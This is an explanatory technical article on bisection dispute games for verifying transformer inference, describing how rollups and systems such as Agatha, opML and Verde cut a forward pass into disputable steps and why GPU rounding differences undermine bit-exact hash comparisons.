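# Bisection dispute games for transformer inference when arithmetic is not bit-exact

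## What is a bisection dispute game, and what does it guarantee?

A bisection dispute game is a protocol that lets a party with little computing power decide which of two stronger parties has given the right answer to a long computation. The stronger parties halve the disputed part of the computation each round until they reach a single step on which they disagree, and the weaker party then runs that step itself. Cryptographers developed the method for cloud computing around 2011. Its best-known use is in optimistic rollups, systems that execute transactions away from a blockchain but publish the transaction data and claimed results on it, so that anyone can recompute and dispute a result. Researchers have since adapted it to neural networks, where a customer who pays for a large model's output would need a lot of computation to check whether that model produced it.

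The method assumes that honest parties who run the same computation get exactly the same result. This holds for rollups because they use simulated processors, on which each instruction has only one correct outcome. It often fails for a language model running on graphics processors (GPUs), because two honest parties' machines may round differently. A disagreement then doesn't prove that anyone cheated.

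### Two answers and a weak referee

Suppose a client hires two companies to run a computation that is too large for its own machine, and they return different answers. The client can't rerun the computation to see who is right. It could hire more companies and take a majority vote, but that gives the correct answer only if most of them are honest. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the client can get the correct answer even if only one of them is honest.

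These protocols have three roles, though their names vary. The provider runs the computation and claims an output, the challenger runs it too and disputes the claim, and the referee decides between them. The referee can be the client or a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain. Every computer in the network has to execute the contract, which severely limits how much computation it can do. *Agatha* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2021) estimates that multiplying two 1000 × 1000 integer matrices on Ethereum would use over 3 billion units of gas, the network's measure of work, when the limit for a whole block was 15 million. A cheap laptop did the same multiplication in 0.39 seconds.

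### Traces, commitments and floating-point numbers

The game treats a computation as a chain of n steps. State 0 is the program with its input, step 1 turns state 0 into state 1, and so on up to state n, which contains the output. A state must include everything the next step might read. The ordered list of states is the trace.

States can run to gigabytes, so the parties exchange hashes of them. A hash function turns data of any size into a short string, typically 256 bits. The same data always produce the same string, and nobody can feasibly find two different pieces of data that share one. A party that publishes the hash of a state reveals nothing useful about the state but is committed to it, so it cannot substitute a different one later. Matching hashes mean that the states are identical, but different hashes show only that the states differ somewhere, perhaps in one bit out of billions,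 and not by how much.

A Merkle tree commits to a large collection of items with a single hash. The items are the leaves, each node above them is the hash of its two children joined together, and the root is the commitment. To prove that an item belongs to the collection, its holder sends the item with one neighbouring hash per level, and the referee recomputes the path up to the root. For a million items that takes about 20 hashes.

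For a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, the computation is usually a forward pass, which is one run of the model on a given text. The model converts the text into a table of numbers, each layer multiplies that table by matrices of learned weights and applies a few simpler functions, and the last layer produces a score for every possible next word or word fragment. A computer stores these numbers in floating-point form, as a fixed count of significant binary digits and a power of two, much like scientific notation. The 32-bit format has 24 such digits. Most sums and products need more, so the machine rounds them. Two results are bit-exact if they agree in every digit, and a hash can detect only this kind of agreement.

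### How the search runs

The parties agree on state 0 and disagree on state n. The referee asks both for a commitment to the state halfway between. If the commitments match, the referee keeps the second half of the steps, and otherwise the first. In either case, the parties agree on the state at the start of that half and disagree on the state at its end. The referee repeats this until one step is left, which takes 30 rounds for a billion steps and 40 for a trillion.

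A toy computation with eight steps shows the whole procedure. It starts from 1, and each step doubles the number and adds 1. The provider makes a mistake in step 6 by not adding the 1.

| State | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 |
| Provider | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 | 63 | 126 | 253 | 507 |

The commitments to 511 and 507 differ, so the referee starts the search. The commitments match at state 4, so the dispute lies between states 4 and 8. They differ at state 6, which narrows the dispute to states 4 to 6, and match at state 5, which leaves only step 6. Both parties agree that the input to this step is 63, but one claims the output is 127 and the other claims 126. In the single-step check, the referee doubles 63, adds 1 to get 127, and rules for the challenger.

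The provider carried out steps 7 and 8 correctly but started from a wrong number. A referee who checked only step 8 would find no error, since 253 doubled plus 1 is 507. The search is useful because it finds a step whose input both parties accept.

### Why it must end at a faulty step

Write *h(i)* for the provider's commitment to state *i* and *h′(i)* for the challenger's. Throughout the search the referee holds two positions *a* < *b* such that

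*h(a)* = *h′(a)* and *h(b)* ≠ *h′(b)*.

At the start, *a* = 0 and *b* = *n*, and both conditions hold because the parties began with the same program and input but reached different outputs. Each round compares their commitments at a midpoint *m*. If the commitments match, *a* moves to *m*, and if they differ, *b* does. Both conditions still hold after either move, and the interval shrinks by about half. After log₂(*n*) rounds, rounded up, *b* = *a* + 1.

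The two parties have now committed to the same state *a* but to different states *a* + 1. If the step from *a* to *a* + 1 has only one correct output for a given input, at most one claim can be correct, and the referee runs the step to find out which, if either.

An honest party wins because it commits only to true states. It has endorsed the state *a* on which the search ends, so *a* is true, and the honest party's next state is the true output of the step. The referee will get the same output when it runs the step. A cheating party can change where the search ends by committing to a false state at any midpoint, but it still loses. In the toy example, the provider could post a false state 4, and the search would then find an error by the provider in the first four steps instead. The disputed step need not be the first at which the traces diverge, since two traces can diverge, match again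 by coincidence and diverge once more. The proof needs only a step where the parties agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.

This guarantees localisation, meaning that a dispute over a false output ends at one step that the referee can show to be wrong. The guarantee covers only the faithful execution of a given program. *Specular* (Ye, Misra and colleagues, 2022) stresses the same limit for rollups, where the referee enforces one particular compiled program, including any bugs in it.

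The proof draws on more assumptions than its brevity suggests:

- Honest parties must agree exactly. Every turn of the search depends on whether two hashes match, and a hash makes no allowance for states that are nearly the same.
- Every step must have one correct output for a given input. Otherwise the referee cannot infer from two different outputs that one of them is wrong.
- The referee must be able to run any single step, and cheaply.
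- The data must be available. The challenger needs the program and the input to build its own trace, and the referee needs the parts of the state that the disputed step reads.
- Replies must have a deadline, or a party that is about to lose would stop answering. Whoever misses the deadline loses, which is fair only if an honest party's messages reach the referee in time.
- At least one party must be honest and actually take part.

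Zheng and colleagues require only two things of the computation itself. The search must be able to locate the disputed step and the referee to judge it efficiently, and every step must have only one correct output for a given input. The remaining assumptions concern the parties and the network, and a blockchain can help satisfy them by taking deposits, keeping time and publishing data. It cannot help satisfy the second condition if a step has more than one correct output.

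The game also relies on the cryptographic assumption that equal hashes mean equal states. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) describes how a cheat could exploit a failure of this assumption. If the cheat finds two consecutive false states with the same hashes as two states in its trace, it can present a valid step in place of a faulty one, and the referee will wrongly reject the challenge. Longer hashes make such states harder to find.

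The assumption that an honest party takes part has caused more argument. Without one, the game still ends, but Arun and colleagues note that the referee will expose every dishonest provider except the last and then accept that one's false output. The rollup Arbitrum, in its *One Step Proof Assumptions*, requires the protocol to do something safe when both parties are malicious, but it does not matter which of them wins. A false claim that nobody disputes is a more serious problem. Teutsch and Reitwießner thought it unrealistic to count on someone checking other people's work for nothing, so their system, Truebit, forces providers to submit a wrong answer about once in a thousand tasks and pays a jackpot to whoever catches it. In *Arbitrum*, Kalodner, Goldfeder and colleagues (2018) replied with a theorem that repeated games of this kind have an equilibrium in which a single checker poses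 as several, drives the others away and can then cheat at will. Their own design still assumes an honest party, but makes the assumption explicit by letting the creator of a contract name the parties who watch over it. Anyone who relies on the contract has to trust at least one of them.

### From refereed games to rollups

The idea of a weak judge between two strong opponents is older than the use of bisection in dispute games. Feige and Kilian (1997) studied such games in complexity theory in *Making Games Short (Extended Abstract)*. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, they showed that a judge limited to a polynomial amount of work can settle any problem solvable in exponential time, if the two opponents may take polynomially many turns. Their technique was arithmetization, which rewrites a computation as statements about polynomials. Later papers cite them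 as an origin of the dispute game, which is more accurate for the setting of a weak judge and two strong opponents than for the bisection search.

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum introduced the search through hashed states in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011). They proved that a client can find the correct answer in a logarithmic number of rounds, using any collision-resistant hash function, as long as one server is honest. They also built a prototype called Quin for ordinary Windows programs. The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the approach its usual name. The search also works over steps other than processor instructions. *VerSum* (van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2014) runs it over a log of function calls and returns, and the later games for neural networks run it over the operations in a model's graph.

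Teutsch and Reitwießner independently devised the same search and applied it to Ethereum, with the network's miners as referee. In their version, only the provider posts commitments. Each round it posts *c* of them, equally spaced, and the challenger names the first one that differs from its own trace. A computation of *t* steps then takes log *t* / log *c* rounds. For a billion steps, *c* = 2 requires 30 rounds and 60 hashes, while *c* = 32 requires 6 rounds and 192 hashes. The larger *c* is often better on a blockchain, where each round may involve a long wait for a reply.

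They also give a shorter game for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of a transformer's arithmetic. The provider claims that *A* × *B* = *C*. The challenger names one wrong entry of *C* and posts the running sums *d*₀, *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ that lead to its own value for that entry. The referee checks only that *d*₀ is 0 and that *dₙ* differs from the provider's entry. The provider must then name a step *k* where *dₖ* does not equal *dₖ*₋₁ plus the next product, and the referee settles the dispute with one multiplication and one addition. The running sums fix an order of addition, which doesn't affect the total for integers but can change its last digits for floating-point numbers.

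Arbitrum's original protocol is closer to plain bisection. The provider splits its claim about *N* instructions into two claims, each covering half of the instructions. The challenger picks the one it rejects, and they repeat this until the claim covers one instruction. Both put down deposits beforehand, and the loser's deposit is split equally between the winner and the referee.

### How a rollup checks one instruction

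At the end of the search, the referee has the hash of the state before the disputed instruction and the hash the provider claims for the state after it, but not the state itself. The provider has to supply a one-step proof, which opens just enough of the committed state for the referee to run the instruction.

Kalodner and colleagues illustrate this with an instruction that adds two numbers, 5 and 3. Arbitrum's virtual machine, a simulated processor designed for such disputes, keeps its numbers on a stack and hashes its whole state as a tree. The proof reveals the next instruction, "add", and the two numbers on top of the stack, and gives only hashes for everything else. The referee checks that these pieces hash to the state both parties accepted. It then replaces 5 and 3 with 8, removes the finished instruction, hashes the new state and compares the result with the provider's claim. The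 stack is built from pairs, each containing the top item and a hash of the rest, so the size of the proof does not depend on the size of the program or its data. According to the developers' post *Introducing Arbitrum, a new layer 2 solution*, the proof is usually around 200 bytes and always under 500.

Optimism, another rollup, uses a more conventional machine called Cannon, which follows the instruction set of MIPS64, an existing family of processors. The *Multithreaded Cannon Fault Proof Virtual Machine* specification defines a step as the execution of a single instruction. The parties first narrow their dispute to one transition between blocks of transactions, and only then run Cannon to produce a trace. Optimism stores the machine's memory in a Merkle tree with 59 levels and 32 bytes in each leaf. The tree covers the full 64-bit address space, which is too large for any blockchain to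 hold. A smart contract re-runs the disputed instruction with at most two memory proofs of less than 2 kilobytes each, one for the instruction and one for any data it loads or stores.

All of this depends on the contract and the parties' software executing each instruction identically. Teutsch and Reitwießner rejected the Intel x86 instruction set, which Quin had used, because every participant would have to simulate it. A slight difference between two simulations could cost an honest party its deposit. They chose a simpler processor design from Google and later moved to WebAssembly, a compact instruction format originally designed for web browsers.

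### Floating point in these machines

The easiest way to keep rounding out of a dispute is to remove floating-point instructions. Ye and colleagues report that both Optimism and Nitro, the later version of Arbitrum, do this. Rollups lose little without floating-point arithmetic, because a ledger can record money in whole units. For speed, Arbitrum compiles the same code twice, into native code for everyday running and into a form of WebAssembly for proofs.

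Some earlier virtual machines have supported floating point or multi-threading, although Zheng and colleagues describe them in general as having neither. The 2018 Arbitrum prototype included a 64-bit floating-point type. This did not endanger its proofs, because under a set rounding rule the IEEE 754 standard fixes the result of each addition or multiplication to the last bit. A machine that executes instructions one after another also fixes the order of additions in a long sum. Cannon now supports several threads, but it simulates a single processor and records which thread is active, so its trace remains a single ordered list.

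One could therefore run a transformer inside such a machine, using floating-point instructions or integer routines that imitate them, and the localisation guarantee would hold in full, but execution would be slow. Zheng and colleagues report that running in a virtual machine slowed three image-recognition networks by an average of 620 times, and those networks are much smaller than current language models. In their alternative, the provider and the challenger run the network natively on their own hardware. The smart contract, acting as referee, emulates floating-point arithmetic only for the one addition or multiplication left in dispute.

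## How is a transformer's forward pass cut into steps that can be disputed?

A dispute game needs an ordered list of steps, each small enough for the referee to run. A rollup gets this list from its virtual machine, which executes one instruction at a time. Programmers write a neural network as a graph of functions on large tables of numbers called tensors, and a GPU carries out thousands of the additions and multiplications inside each function at once. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as a step. Most designs start with operators, the functions in the graph, such as matrix multiplication. Some then cut the disputed operator further, down to a single instruction or scalar operation (one addition or multiplication of two numbers).

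### Why compiling the model to instructions fails

Large models can't simply be compiled for a rollup's virtual machine and disputed with the unchanged game, for two reasons given in *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024). First, everything has to run inside the simulated machine, which can't use a GPU or work in parallel. Second, the 32-bit MIPS machine that *opML* started from can address only 4 GB of memory, whereas the weights of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model take up about 26 GB at four bytes each. A 64-bit machine such as the current version of Cannon can address enough memory for the model, but it still simulates one processor.

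Zheng and colleagues estimated the 620-fold average slowdown for virtual machines from measured speeds of individual Ethereum virtual machine instructions. They used these speeds to calculate how long three image-recognition networks would take, with integer arithmetic in place of floating point. Part of the slowdown comes from losing parallelism. VGG16, the largest of the three networks, took 0.076 seconds on a processor with many cores and 0.439 seconds on a single thread. These were ordinary processors, so the slowdown relative to GPUs would be larger.

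Proving adds further work because every write to the machine's memory requires updating the hashes on a path to the root of its Merkle tree (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). The trace is also very long. VGG16 needs about 30 billion scalar operations for one image, and Zheng and colleagues estimate that storing them all would take over 600 GB of memory.

### A graph in a fixed order

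*SAKSHI* (2023), a design for a decentralised AI platform, was an early proposal for cutting the model itself into steps. It treats a network as a sequence of layers and bisects to the first layer whose output the parties dispute. It also notes that a model's operations form a graph with branches, which complicates the bisection. In a chain, each step reads only the previous step's output, so parties who agree on one output agree on everything that later steps need. But an operator in a graph may also read a tensor produced much earlier, and agreement on the latest output doesn't settle whether the parties agree on that tensor.

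The graph has no cycles, so the parties can still put its operators in topological order, with each one after all the operators it reads from. They must all use the same order. The protocol must also catch disputes about tensors from earlier steps. One way is to define the state as everything computed so far. The other is to give each operator a record that lists its function, the source of each input, and the hashes of the tensors.

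The parties search the records for the first one on which they differ, so they agree on every earlier record. If they differ about an input, that input came either from an earlier operator or from data fixed at the start, such as the weights. Both parties have already accepted that source, so the referee looks it up and checks which party's hash matches it. This takes no arithmetic beyond hashing. The referee has to recompute something only if the parties agree on an operator's inputs but claim different outputs.

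### One transformer layer

A model with the dimensions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, for example, has 32 layers and represents each token (a word or word fragment) by 4,096 numbers. For a 1,000-token prompt, each layer receives a table of 1,000 × 4,096 numbers. At a moderate level of detail, one layer can be divided into 19 operators.

| Operators | Function | Reads from | Scalar operations |
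|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normalise each row | layer input | under 1 billion |
| 2, 3, 4 | Multiply by weight matrices to get queries, keys and values | 1, weights | 34 billion each |
| 5, 6 | Rotate queries and keys according to their position | 2, 3 | under 1 billion |
| 7 | Multiply queries by keys to get attention scores | 5, 6 | 8 billion |
| 8, 9 | Scale and mask the scores, then turn them into proportions (softmax) | 7 | under 1 billion |
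| 10 | Average the values in those proportions | 4, 9 | 8 billion |
| 11 | Multiply by a weight matrix | 10, weights | 34 billion |
| 12 | Add the layer input | 11, layer input | 4 million |
| 13 | Normalise each row | 12 | under 1 billion |
| 14, 15 | Multiply by two wider weight matrices | 13, weights | 90 billion each |
| 16, 17 | Apply a curved function to one result and multiply by the other | 14, 15 | under 1 billion |
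| 18 | Multiply by a weight matrix | 17, weights | 90 billion |
| 19 | Add the output of operator 12 | 12, 18 | 4 million |

The whole model has about 600 such operators. Common file formats split normalisations and rotations into several smaller operators, which can raise the count to a few thousand.

Before any run, the parties commit to the weights, the list of operators and their connections, and the prompt. During the run, each party hashes the tensors that pass between operators. The record for operator 2, the query projection, would contain the function "matrix multiplication", pointers to operator 1 and to one weight matrix, and hashes of the two inputs and the output. In 32-bit format, the hashed weight matrix takes 67 MB, and the other input and the output take 16 MB each.

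Operator 12 shows why the records need pointers. It adds the output of operator 11 to the layer input, which the previous layer produced. A cheating provider could carry out operators 1 to 11 correctly, then replace the layer input with a different table and do the addition correctly. Checking the addition alone would not reveal the substitution. With the pointer, the referee can find the record of the operator that produced the layer input and see that its hash does not match the table the provider used.

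### Agatha: operators, then scalar operations

In Agatha, a system Zheng and colleagues built in 2021, a smart contract on Ethereum decides disputes. Each search uses two Merkle trees. One holds the symbolic steps, such as "multiply input 2 by input 6", and both parties approve its root in advance. The other holds the same steps with actual values, and each party builds its own.

1. The provider runs the network natively and posts a hash of the result.
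2. If a challenger disagrees, the provider commits to its tree of operators with their values.
3. The provider reveals the hashes one level below the root, up to 32 of them. The challenger picks the leftmost one that differs from its own tree, and they repeat this one level down until they reach a single operator. The contract checks each set of hashes against the hash above it.
4. Both parties expand the disputed operator into scalar operations, build trees for these, and search again in the same way.
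5. The contract emulates the scalar operation in dispute.

The challenger always picks the leftmost difference, so the search ends at the first record on which the parties differ. In the first phase, a record identifies its operator by the root of the tree of scalar operations that the operator expands into. The root specifies the order in which to add the products in a matrix multiplication, which the name "matrix multiplication" would not.

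A record in Agatha lists a step's inputs but not its output, so an error first appears in the record of a later step that uses the wrong output. Zheng and colleagues illustrate their trees with a small integer multiplication, whose first entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17. Suppose the provider computes 2 × 6 as 13. Its record for that step is correct, because it contains only "2 × 6". The parties first differ at the addition, where the provider has 5 + 13 and the challenger has 5 + 12. The provider must open the symbolic tree to show which step supplies the second number, and open its own tree to show what values went into that step. The contract multiplies 2 by 6, gets 12, and rules against the provider.

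A single tree over all of VGG16 would need about 35 rounds of binary search, or 7 rounds with 32 branches. As in Truebit, more branches mean fewer rounds but more hashes. On the smallest of the three networks, 32 branches used the least gas. Splitting the search into two phases mainly saves memory, because after the first phase the parties have to expand only one operator instead of all of them. VGG16 has only 186 operators, so the first phase takes 2 rounds.

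The overhead was low for these networks. Native execution, including hashing the output, took on average 3.0% longer than the unmodified software. An undisputed result used about 63,000 gas, as much as three simple payments on Ethereum. The most expensive dispute used about 1.8 million gas, as much as 86 such payments. Most of that gas went to exchanging hashes, and a negligible share went to the emulated floating-point operation. By the same paper's estimate, running VGG16 entirely in a contract would take around 90 billion gas.

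The largest of these networks, VGG16, has only 133 MB of weights. The query projection in the example layer alone needs 34 billion scalar operations, slightly more than all of VGG16. At Agatha's storage rate, expanding that operator would again take over 600 GB, so a transformer of this size needs at least one more level between the operator and the scalar operation.

### opML: operators, then virtual-machine instructions

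Conway and colleagues keep the virtual machine but use it only for the operator in dispute. They compile the model's code twice, once for fast native execution on CPUs or GPUs and once into MIPS instructions.

1. The parties treat the whole graph, with all the results stored in it so far, as the state. Computing one more operator moves it to the next state.
2. They bisect over these states. In each round the challenger claims a state at the midpoint and the provider accepts or rejects it. Both can compute the states natively.
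3. When one operator is left, they load its program into an empty virtual machine, together with the Merkle root of the state before it.
4. They bisect over the machine's instructions, and a smart contract runs the last one.

The state in step 1 includes every earlier result, so this design does not need to trace inputs back to their source. The virtual machine at first receives only the root of that state. When the program needs a piece of data, the machine fetches it by its hash and later discards it to make room for the next. Conway and colleagues call this lazy loading, and it lets a machine with 4 GB of memory work on a 26 GB model.

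Between the two searches, the contract must check the virtual machine's starting state, because a party that could start the machine from a false state would win the second search unfairly. Building the starting state is too much work for an Ethereum contract, so the parties give it a zero-knowledge proof, a short cryptographic certificate, that the starting state follows from the one they agreed on. A Merkle proof then links the machine's output to the state that each party claimed after the operator.

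For a graph of *n* operators with *m* instructions each, a single search needs a tree of size proportional to *mn*, while two searches need only *m* + *n*. The time saved depends on how much faster an operator runs on native hardware than in the virtual machine, which Conway and colleagues put at tens to hundreds of times. They derive these gains from a formula rather than from timed disputes. The disputed operator still has to run in the virtual machine, which may take very long for one of a transformer's large multiplications, and Conway and colleagues expect to add further phases in such cases. Allen and colleagues raise the same problem with opML, whose MIPS machine can't parallelise a large matrix operation and still has to do the hashing for each write to memory.

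opML also adds a small cost to undisputed results, to make sure that challengers are actually checking. The provider first posts only a hash of its result combined with its own address. Each challenger combines the result with its address in the same way, and if the hash falls below a threshold it must reply or lose a deposit. A challenger can't know whether it has to reply without the result. For a query with $0.001 of computing cost, Conway and colleagues estimate that this adds $0.002.

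### Verde: training steps, then operators

Arun and colleagues designed Verde for training as well as inference, and for a referee more powerful than a smart contract, such as the client's own computer. Each training step runs the model forward, works out how to adjust the weights, and updates them. The providers save and hash the model's state at intervals. In a dispute, the referee finds the first interval whose final hashes differ, and the providers re-run it, saving and hashing more often. They repeat this until one training step remains.

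A provider that saves more checkpoints has to repeat less of the training. With 20 checkpoints at each level, it repeats less than 6% and needs a few hundred gigabytes to store the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 100, it repeats about 1% and needs a few terabytes.

The providers then send the referee the hashes of all the operator records in the disputed step. The referee confirms that they combine into the commitment from the first phase, so that neither provider can switch to a different trace. It finds the first record that differs and asks both providers to open it. There are three ways in which the two records can differ:

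- If the operator or its connections differ, the referee consults the graph that the client specified.
- If an input hash differs, the referee traces the input to its source. Should a provider have used cheaper weights in the query projection, for instance, it can't produce a Merkle proof that they belong to the committed model. For an input that came from another operator, the referee opens that operator's record, on which both providers agree.
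- If only an output hash differs, the referee gets the input tensors from the providers and runs the operator. It can also have them split the operator into smaller ones and continue the search.

Binary search over a few thousand operators would take 11 to 13 rounds. Sending all the hashes at once takes one round and about 100 kilobytes for 3,000 operators, which suits a client on an ordinary network connection but works poorly on a blockchain. Arun and colleagues estimate that running one operator takes the referee about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The providers together use at least twice as much compute as an unverified run, because two of them do the whole task.

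The first phase involves much less work for inference. A language model normally needs one forward pass for each token it writes, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes how a checker who already has the finished answer can process all of its tokens in one forward pass, because each position depends only on those before it. The parties can then dispute that single pass, provided it gives exactly the same numbers as the token-by-token run. Gensyn, the company behind Verde, uses it in Judge, its service for verifying evaluations made by models.

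### Where should the cutting stop?

The three protocols end at different steps mainly because they have different referees. The table shows what a referee would have to recompute at each level if the provider got the query projection wrong for the example model and prompt. The counts leave out the operators that take less compute, which would hardly change the totals.

| Size of a step | Steps in the forward pass | Rounds of binary search | Work for the referee |
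|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 | 5 | 420 billion scalar operations, using 810 MB of weights |
| Operator | about 600 | 10 | 34 billion scalar operations, using 67 MB of weights and 16 MB of other input |
| One number in an output tensor | about 6 billion | 33 | 8,191 scalar operations on 33 kB of data |
| Scalar operation | about 13.5 trillion | 44 | one multiplication or addition |

A laptop can run the query projection in seconds, so a client who acts as referee can stop the bisection at the operator. The game is then short, and the providers don't have to produce a trace of scalar operations. A contract on Ethereum has to continue down to scalar operations. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025) proposes to bisect over the layers of a transformer, then over the matrix multiplications in the disputed layer, and to run the last operation on the blockchain or hand it to a trusted verifier contract.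 If that operation is an entire projection, only the verifier contract is realistic, because multiplying two 1000 × 1000 integer matrices already exceeds Ethereum's block limit many times over, and the query projection is about 17 times as large.

A natural stopping place between the two is a single output number. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cuts the computation there. It numbers all the neurons in a network in topological order and pairs each neuron's value with a hash of all the values before it. The parties bisect over these pairs. Because of the hash, they can agree at a position only if they agree on everything up to it, so the search ends at the first neuron on which they differ. They then open the values and weights that feed into this neuron, and the referee recomputes one weighted sum. This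 rule assumes fixed weights, which suits the projections in a transformer. Attention scores are products of two computed values, so operators 7 and 10 in the example would need a different rule.

This middle level also solves the storage problem that a large projection causes for Agatha. The output of the query projection has about 4.1 million numbers. Finding the wrong one takes 22 rounds, and finding the wrong scalar operation inside it takes another 13. The total of 35 is the same as for a direct search, but the parties would have to expand only 8,191 scalar operations instead of 34 billion. The matrix game that Teutsch and Reitwießner described for Truebit takes fewer rounds, because the challenger names a wrong entry directly.

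Long games also let dishonest challengers delay a correct result. Each challenger loses the dispute but can first force the provider through a whole game. Zheng and colleagues therefore give a worst-case time that grows in proportion to the number of challengers.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Patankar and colleagues, 2026) fixes the GPU architecture and settles disputes by rerunning the whole inference instead of cutting it into steps. The referee must therefore be able to run the model.

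### Computations whose path depends on the data

Agatha and Verde both assume a graph that the parties can write out in full before the run. A forward pass of a standard transformer fits this assumption well, since it applies the same operators in the same order for any prompt. A complete program may not fit, because the number of passes can be unknown beforehand, as when a model generates text until it produces an end marker or a program calls the model inside a loop. To fit such a program into Agatha, the parties would have to unroll every possible path in advance.

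Arbigraph, by Mirkin, Chen and colleagues (2025), removes this restriction with two graphs. As Allen and colleagues describe it, the parties first commit to a symbolic graph of the program's control flow, such as loops and branches, and its data dependencies. Each party then runs the program and commits to an execution graph that records the run. Mirkin and colleagues report that the design can express any program, reads memory in constant time and allows parallel execution. In their tests on matrix multiplication and language-model inference, the gain from parallelism grew linearly with matrix size. They also deployed it on the Avalanche blockchain to measure its practical cost.

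Allen and colleagues, who include one of Arbigraph's designers, say it is an open research question which of these systems adds the least overhead to an unverified run on GPUs.

### Every level has to match exactly

The three main protocols, Agatha, opML and Verde, compare hashes, so they assume that honest parties compute bit-exact results. Arbigraph's dispute process and the neuron-level search make the same assumption. *SAKSHI* also requires deterministic inference, and suggests that fixing the random state is enough. The three main protocols also control the arithmetic. Agatha and opML do this largely by replacing floating-point numbers with integers or fixed-point numbers, and Verde does it by fixing the order of floating-point operations. *TAO* (2025) keeps the search over an operator graph but guides it by tolerances instead of exact matches.

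Cutting the computation at two levels makes the requirement stricter than in a rollup. In Agatha, four programs have to agree: the fast native run, the run that stops after each operator, the run that steps through each scalar operation, and the contract. Suppose an honest provider's software adds the 4,096 products in a query projection in eight parallel groups, while the agreed list of scalar operations adds them from left to right. With floating-point numbers, the provider may then be unable to reproduce its own committed output in the second phase, even if the challenger used identical hardware and got the same result.

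## Why do honest GPUs disagree about the same forward pass?

Honest parties get different numbers mainly because computers round after almost every addition, so a sum depends on the order of the additions. GPU software picks an order that suits the hardware and the size of the matrices, and some GPU instructions also round in nonstandard ways.

### Addition depends on order

In 32-bit floating point, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Neighbouring numbers around 10⁸ are 8 apart in this format, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. Subtracting first requires no rounding.

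Floating-point addition isn't associative, so the way terms are grouped can change the total. A program in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different results. Each entry of the query projection in the example layer is a sum of 4,096 products, which leaves far more room for variation. Arun and colleagues stress that hardware can follow the IEEE 754 standard for every addition and still produce different totals, because the standard doesn't specify the order of the additions.

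### Three meanings of "deterministic"

People call a computation deterministic when they mean one of three things:

- It is repeatable on one machine: the same GPU, software and inputs give the same bits every time.
- It is independent of the batch, the group of requests that a server runs through the model together. A request then gets the same bits whichever other requests share its batch.
- It is identical across hardware: different types of GPU give the same bits.

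Repeatability, batch independence and agreement across GPU types do not imply one another. Ordinary matrix multiplication on a GPU is usually repeatable, but its results change with the batch. Thinking Machines wrote kernels (GPU programs that carry out an operator) whose results are independent of the batch but can still differ between GPU types. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents kernels that give identical bits on three GPU types but are guaranteed to be batch-independent only for small batches.

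The table shows which of these properties each source of variation can break.

| What varies | Between repeated runs on one machine | Between batches | Between GPU types |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a kernel splits a sum | No | Yes, if the split depends on the number of rows | Yes |
| Order of atomic additions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which kernel the software selects | No, except after re-tuning | Yes | Yes |
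| Fused operations | No | Only if the kernel changes | Often |
| Approximate exponentials | No | Only if the kernel changes | Often |
| Tensor-core rounding | No | Only if the instruction changes | Yes |
| Sums across several GPUs | Usually not | Possibly | Yes, and with the number of GPUs |

### How a kernel splits a sum

A GPU adds a long list of numbers in parallel. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng et al., 2026) describes three levels of addition. Each thread adds the numbers it holds, then the 32 threads of a group called a warp combine their totals, and finally the warps combine theirs. The number of threads and the share of numbers each one holds determine which numbers are added together first. A compiled kernel fixes both, so it always adds in the same order.

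A matrix multiplication kernel usually computes each output entry's whole sum in one place. If the output has too few entries to keep the GPU busy, the kernel may instead use split-K, which cuts each sum into segments, computes them in different parts of the chip and adds the partial sums. Yang and colleagues found that cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library, cut a sum of 576 products into three segments of 192 on one recent Nvidia GPU.

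The kernel can add the partial sums in a fixed order, or it can use atomic additions, where each part of the chip adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes. With atomic additions, the order can change from run to run. *TAO* lists them as one reason repeated runs on the same GPU can differ. Thinking Machines argues that this doesn't explain the differences in language models, because a typical forward pass contains no atomic additions. In its test, a GPU multiplied the same two 2048 × 2048 matrices 1,000 times and produced identical bits each time.

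That test covers only one operator, and results would still vary on a server whose kernels use atomic additions. The problem *TAO* raises therefore applies to particular kernels, not to GPUs in general. Avoiding atomic additions adds little running time. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility* (2024) timed several ways of adding about 4 million numbers. The fastest method on Nvidia GPUs was not repeatable, but it was less than 0.2% faster than a repeatable one on the older V100 and at most 7.8% faster on the newer GH200.

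### Kernel choice and the batch

A library such as cuBLAS contains many kernels for matrix multiplication and chooses one based on the GPU and the dimensions of the matrices. One dimension is the number of tokens the model is processing. When a server generates text for 32 requests at once, each request contributes one row to the matrix. With a single request, the matrix has only one row, and the fastest kernel for that case often uses different instructions.

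Thinking Machines shows the effect by multiplying a matrix of 2,048 rows by another matrix, then multiplying the first row alone by the same matrix. The two results for that row differ by up to 1,669, even though each calculation gives the same answer every time it runs. This is an extreme case because the inputs produce sums with products as large as a million that mostly cancel out.

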